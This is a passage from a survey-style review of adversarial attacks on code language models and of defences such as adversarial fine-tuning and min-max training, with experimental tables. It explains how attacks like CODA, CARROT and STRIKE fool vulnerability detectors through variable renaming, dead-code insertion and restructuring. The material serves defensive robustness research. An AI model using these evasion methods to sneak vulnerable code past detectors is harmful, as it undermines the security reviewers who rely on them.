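Wang et al. and Sun et al. both tested fine-tuning on adversarial examples prepared in advance. Neither team kept attacking the model while it trained, so their results are evidence against a single round of adversarial fine-tuning but provide little evidence about min-max training.

In both cases, min-max training would have gone on to train the model on the examples that the new attack found, which were renamings for the hardened Llama and altered functions for the mixed search model. Further training might have fixed these weaknesses, but it might also have reopened the old ones, for instance by making Llama vulnerable to comments again while it learned to cope with renaming. Finding out would require an experiment that continued the attack during further training.

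Min-max training wouldn't remove the conflict between robustness and search quality either. Names help a search model find the right function, and they are also what the attacker changes. The two versions of CodeT5+ are at opposite ends of this trade-off, and giving more weight to attacked programs during min-max training could make a model more robust but worse at search.

How researchers test a defence also affects comparisons between published results. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attacked each of their trained models directly, so their 2020 gains from min-max training were measured against a new search, but ALERT's 87.59% was not. Comparing the two numbers directly would make adversarial fine-tuning look far stronger than min-max training, when most of the difference could come from the easier test. In the RNNS results, 95% of new attacks succeeded against one of the models behind the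 87.59% average, which shows how large that effect can be.

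## Does the protection extend to kinds of edit absent from training?

Training on one kind of edit can protect a model against another, but in experiments the protection ranges from nearly full to almost none. The main experiments replay stored examples, so they don't show how much protection would remain against a new attack.

### Inside and outside the permitted set

A new attack may find a harmful variant in S(x) that the training search missed. More computation during training could fix this failure.

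More computation doesn't help if the edit lies outside S(x), as added dead code does when S(x) contains only renamings. Like the name `valid` in the three-name example, the edited program doesn't affect the min-max objective. It affects the augmentation objective only if someone put it in the added set A. The detector could therefore misclassify the edited program even after perfect training.

An edit can be of a familiar type and still fall outside S(x). ALERT considers only natural-looking names, so the set it searches probably excludes renaming `len` to `qzx_77`, even though renaming is a familiar type of edit.

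### Two expectations

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes the hope that training on edited programs will teach a model more abstract representations of what code does. A model that relied only on behaviour would withstand every behaviour-preserving edit, including kinds absent from its training. *SemRep* (2026), which trains a language model explicitly on behaviour-preserving transformations, suggests that a model might achieve this by converting edited code back to a standard form or by learning to recognise that two versions are equivalent.

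The model may instead learn to ignore only the patterns it saw in training. That also lowers the training loss, and it may take a much smaller change to the weights.

A variation on the three-name detector shows how both could happen. Suppose the detector adds up one weight for each different word in `greet`, wherever the word appears. The word `safe` has a weight of −3, `done` has a weight of −2, and the weights of the other words add up to 1. The team then trains on renamings until `safe` has a weight of 0.

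| Edit | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rename `len` to `safe` | 2.13 | 0.31 |
| Add `if (0) { puts("safe"); }` | 2.13 | 0.31 |
| Add `if (0) { puts("done"); }` | 1.31 | 1.31 |

Training on renamings also protects the detector against the first piece of dead code, because that code contains the same word. It doesn't protect against the second, because no training program contains `done`, so the gradient for that word's weight is always zero. In this detector, protection extends to a new kind of edit only when that edit depends on the same weakness as the edits used in training.

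### Renaming against renaming with restructuring

Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, trained models on the examples of one attack and tested them on those of others. They used three attacks, whose edits overlap:

| Attack | Renames variables | Adds dead code | Rewrites structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | Yes | No | No |
| CARROT | Yes | Yes | No |
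| CODA | Yes | No | Yes |

CODA, their own attack, takes the model's second most likely answer and finds similar training programs for which that answer is right. It then makes the target program look more like them, first by rewriting loops, branches and calculations, and then by using their variable names. In one example, CodeBERT correctly classified a sorting function with 96.52% confidence. CODA changed its `for` loops to `while` loops and renamed `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`, as in a function that checks for palindromes. CodeBERT then classified the sorting function as a palindrome checker with 90.88% confidence.

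The experiment went as follows:

1. Split the test set into two halves.
2. Run each attack on the first half and keep one edited version of every program.
3. For each attack, add its edited programs to the training set and fine-tune a copy of the model.
4. Run each attack on the second half, and test the fine-tuned models on the examples that revealed errors.

Step 4 used a fixed set of stored examples instead of searching for new ones against each fine-tuned model. The table gives averages over three models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5) and five tasks. The last three columns show the share of stored examples that the fine-tuned models got right.

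| Trained on | Clean accuracy | CARROT examples | ALERT examples | CODA examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT | 86.4% | 56.4% | 51.6% | 49.7% |
| ALERT | 86.4% | 46.6% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| CODA | 86.9% | 62.2% | 65.7% | 74.0% |

Clean accuracy averaged 86.8% before fine-tuning, so none of the three defences cost much.

Models trained on ALERT's renamings did about as well on CODA's examples as on ALERT's own. CODA both restructures code and renames variables, and its success depends more on the renaming. Its average success rate against CodeBERT fell from 73.0% to 35.1% without renaming, but only to 62.7% without restructuring. Much of the apparent transfer from renaming to restructuring may therefore be transfer from one set of names to another.

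Training on CODA's examples gave the best protection overall, even against CARROT, which can add dead code. On the other attacks' examples, it lost only five of 30 comparisons, each time to training on the same attack that supplied the test examples. CodeGPTSensor also generally did best when its training and test examples came from the same attack.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table shows results on CODA's examples by task, averaged over the three models. It also lists clean accuracy for the original models and for those trained on CODA's examples.

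| Task | Clean accuracy, before → after | Trained on ALERT | Trained on CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 63.7% → 63.3% | 34.0% | 41.8% |
| Clone detection | 97.5% → 97.7% | 60.3% | 87.5% |
| Authorship | 90.7% → 91.4% | 58.8% | 77.9% |
| Recognising a program's function | 98.5% → 98.6% | 73.9% | 84.1% |
| Predicting defects and their type | 83.3% → 83.5% | 63.8% | 78.4% |

In clone detection, training on renaming alone left a gap of 27 points. In vulnerability detection, neither defence worked well. Even after training on the kind of edit CODA uses, the detectors still made more than half of the original mistakes.

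### Renaming against inserted code

Attacks that share no kind of edit give a cleaner test. In *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared an attack that only inserts code with two that only rename variables, ALERT and a version of CARROT that picks names at random.

GraphCodeAttack searches syntax trees for small structures, such as an `if` statement with a comparison, that tend to accompany one of the target model's answers and not the others. It inserts these structures as code that never runs, and a separate language model fills in the names and values.

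For the defence, they gave each training program a 50% chance of receiving up to five random insertions, without running the attack. This is data augmentation, although the inserted structures come from studying the original model's predictions. They compared the resulting models with the hardened models from the ALERT project and with models fine-tuned on CARROT's examples. All the test examples were stored from attacks on the original models.

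The results for authorship varied most. The last three columns give the share of examples that each fine-tuned model got right.

| Model | Trained on | CARROT (renaming) | ALERT (renaming) | GraphCodeAttack (insertion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | CARROT | 25.3% | 81.0% | 29.2% |
| CodeBERT | ALERT | 67.8% | 87.4% | 60.7% |
| CodeBERT | Random insertions | 37.9% | 81.0% | 76.6% |
| GraphCodeBERT | CARROT | 0.0% | 51.4% | 1.0% |
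| GraphCodeBERT | ALERT | 2.5% | 96.2% | 2.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Random insertions | 2.5% | 91.4% | 41.4% |

For GraphCodeBERT, training on ALERT's renamings gave almost no protection against inserted code. Training on insertions, however, fixed 91.4% of ALERT's renamings, nearly as many as training on ALERT itself. The type of edit alone did not decide the outcome, since training on ALERT fixed only 2.5% of CARROT's examples even though both rename variables.

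Nguyen and colleagues suggest that CARROT is hard to defend against because its names don't have to look natural and can therefore differ more from the originals. The errors caused by ALERT's examples seem easy to fix, since five of the six models got at least 81% of the examples right. Many of these examples may have only just fooled the original model, in which case almost any further training would correct the errors. High scores on them are therefore weak evidence of transfer, and the authorship test set is also small.

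The other two tasks provide less evidence about transfer. In vulnerability detection, every defence got between 49% and 61% of the CARROT and GraphCodeAttack examples right, where guessing between the two answers would score about 50%. In clone detection, every combination scored between 90% and 98%, but there was no control model with extra training on unedited programs. Nguyen and colleagues also don't report the fine-tuned models' accuracy on unedited programs, so whether fine-tuning reduced it is unknown.

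### A wider attack as training data

If training on one kind of edit doesn't protect against all the others, training on several kinds at once might. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* tests this with an attack called STRIKE, which uses a language model to generate candidate edits that add dead code, rewrite loops and conditions, or reorder statements. STRIKE searches for the combinations that most reduce the target model's confidence in the right answer, then renames variables greedily to reduce it further.

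The test has the same design as Tian and colleagues', with a split test set and fixed examples from each attack. For vulnerability detection, the fine-tuned models got the following shares of STRIKE's examples right, averaged over CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5:

| Trained on | Kinds of edit | STRIKE examples |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT | Renaming | 50.8% |
| CODA | Renaming, restructuring | 55.4% |
| STRIKE | Renaming, restructuring, dead code, reordering | 68.6% |

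The wider the range of edits in training, the better the result, but all three scores are low. Renaming alone did no better than guessing. STRIKE's 68.6% is only slightly above the 64% or so that an undefended detector with the usual accuracy and unrelated mistakes would score. (The paper says its data come from Juliet, a suite of C test programs. The size of each split and CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76% are identical to the figures that Tian and colleagues give for functions from the Devign paper.)

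The advantage is clearer in clone detection. For CodeGPT and CodeT5, training on STRIKE fixed 90% and 92% of STRIKE's examples, and training on CODA fixed 85%. Training on any of three renaming attacks (ALERT, BeamAttack and ITGen) fixed 71% to 83%. The models trained on STRIKE also got 89% to 96% of the renaming attacks' examples right, so including other edits didn't stop them from learning to handle renaming. Clean accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point on both tasks.

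For code summaries, the choice of training attack made little difference. The measure was BLEU-4, which compares four-word sequences in the model's summary with those in a reference summary. The original models scored zero on the stored examples by construction, and about 20 out of 100 on ordinary code. On ALERT's examples, models trained on STRIKE scored 13.6 and models trained on ALERT scored 12.9.

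Tests on stored examples can also miss new weaknesses, such as Llama's greater vulnerability to renaming after fine-tuning. If a defence corrected the model's errors on old renamings but made it more sensitive to dead code, these tests would show only the improvement.

### Min-max training and pre-training

The three experiments use examples or insertions prepared in advance, so they provide little evidence about whether min-max training transfers better. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained models by min-max on single edits, and these models held up fairly well against five edits in a row, but the sequences used the same eight types of edit as the training. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a code model by min-max on one family of edits and test it on another.

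Some protection against unfamiliar edits may come from pre-training. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) applied four structural edits, such as negating a condition or converting a loop, to test functions. Most detectors performed worse, but UniXCoder's performance held steady, which the paper attributes to the model's contrastive pre-training.

However, no attack chose those edits. In Wang and colleagues' retest of SPACE, real attacks succeeded against an undefended UniXCoder more than half the time. A model can therefore be stable under routine restructuring and still be easy to fool. *SemRep* also reports better robustness than its baseline on a code-editing test. Both its training and its test use behaviour-preserving edits, so the result is stronger evidence for training on such edits than for transfer to a new kind.

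### Choosing what goes into S(x)

Protection doesn't transfer reliably to kinds of edit absent from training, so a defender should train on the edits a real attacker could make, even those that are inconvenient to generate. Someone who submits code for review can rename variables, restructure loops and insert statements at once.

One dataset isn't enough to show which edits matter most. In *HogVul*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind ALERT, attacked vulnerability detectors with ALERT, with DIP, which inserts dead code, and with their own attack, which combines renaming with restructuring. The table gives each attack's success rate against CodeT5 on three collections of C and C++ functions.

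| Dataset | Renaming (ALERT) | Dead code (DIP) | Renaming and restructuring (HogVul) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 81.5% | 53.1% | 97.3% |
| DiverseVul | 60.0% | 74.5% | 96.5% |
| BigVul | 48.1% | 72.3% | 84.8% |

Renaming did more damage than dead code on Devign, but less on the other two datasets. The combined attack was the strongest on all three, so S(x) should include combinations of edits as well as single ones.

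Variety within each type of edit also matters. The poor results against CARROT are a reason to include strange names as well as natural ones. Dead code should vary in its content and position, or the model may learn to recognise one standard block.

If a tool deletes comments or standardises names before the model reads the code, S(x) doesn't need to include edits to comments or names, and the search can concentrate on the remaining edits. It's also worth keeping one family of edits out of training and running a new attack with it on the finished model, which measures transfer directly.

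### What a wider set costs

The number of variants multiplies when an attacker can combine edits. Suppose `len` has 29,881 possible new names, and the attacker can also insert one of 100 dead statements at any of five places. If the attacker can skip either edit, there are 29,882 × 501 combinations, or about 15 million. A search that tries 1,000 variants covers 3.3% of the renamings but less than 0.01% of the combinations. With the same computing budget, widening S(x) can therefore weaken the inner maximisation.

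Better searches reduce the problem but still take a lot of computation. STRIKE ran CodeBERT an average of 1,505 times for each function it attacked in vulnerability detection. At that rate, attacking all 21,854 training functions would take about 33 million runs for each pass through the data, plus some 81,000 requests to the language model that writes the edits. That may be feasible once, for adversarial fine-tuning, but min-max training would have to repeat the attacks as the weights change.

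More ambitious edits are also more likely to go wrong. STRIKE's designers checked every final candidate by comparing its code with the original:

| Edit | Failed the check | Couldn't be verified |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 0.19% | 0.23% |
| Dead code | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Reordered statements | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Rewritten loops and conditions | 1.83% | 5.53% |

They also compiled and ran about 88% of the edited vulnerability-detection programs, and between 1.2% and 1.6% of those behaved differently from the originals.

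A small rate of faulty rewrites can do more harm in min-max training than in random augmentation. Suppose a faulty rewrite of `greet` adds a length check that removes the overflow. A good detector will correctly call the new version safe, but the stored label is still "vulnerable". The loss is therefore high, and the inner maximisation is likely to choose this version over valid ones, whereas random augmentation would include it only as often as it occurred. The detector then learns to flag code that has no bug.

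*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) characterises a code transformation by its effect on the true labels of a particular dataset. This is a sensible way to check a candidate for S(x), because an edit that preserves the labels in one dataset may change them in another.

Training on a wider set of edits can also make the model rely less on helpful information, such as the names that the code-search model needed to find the right function. Fine-tuning on CODA's and STRIKE's examples had little effect on clean accuracy, but both studies mixed these examples with the original training data.

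How much a model can safely ignore depends on its task. An authorship model may need a programmer's habits, such as preferring `while` loops or short variable names. If S(x) let an attacker change all of these habits, the model would have little evidence of who wrote the code. A vulnerability detector would lose less information, because neither habit affects whether `greet` overflows.
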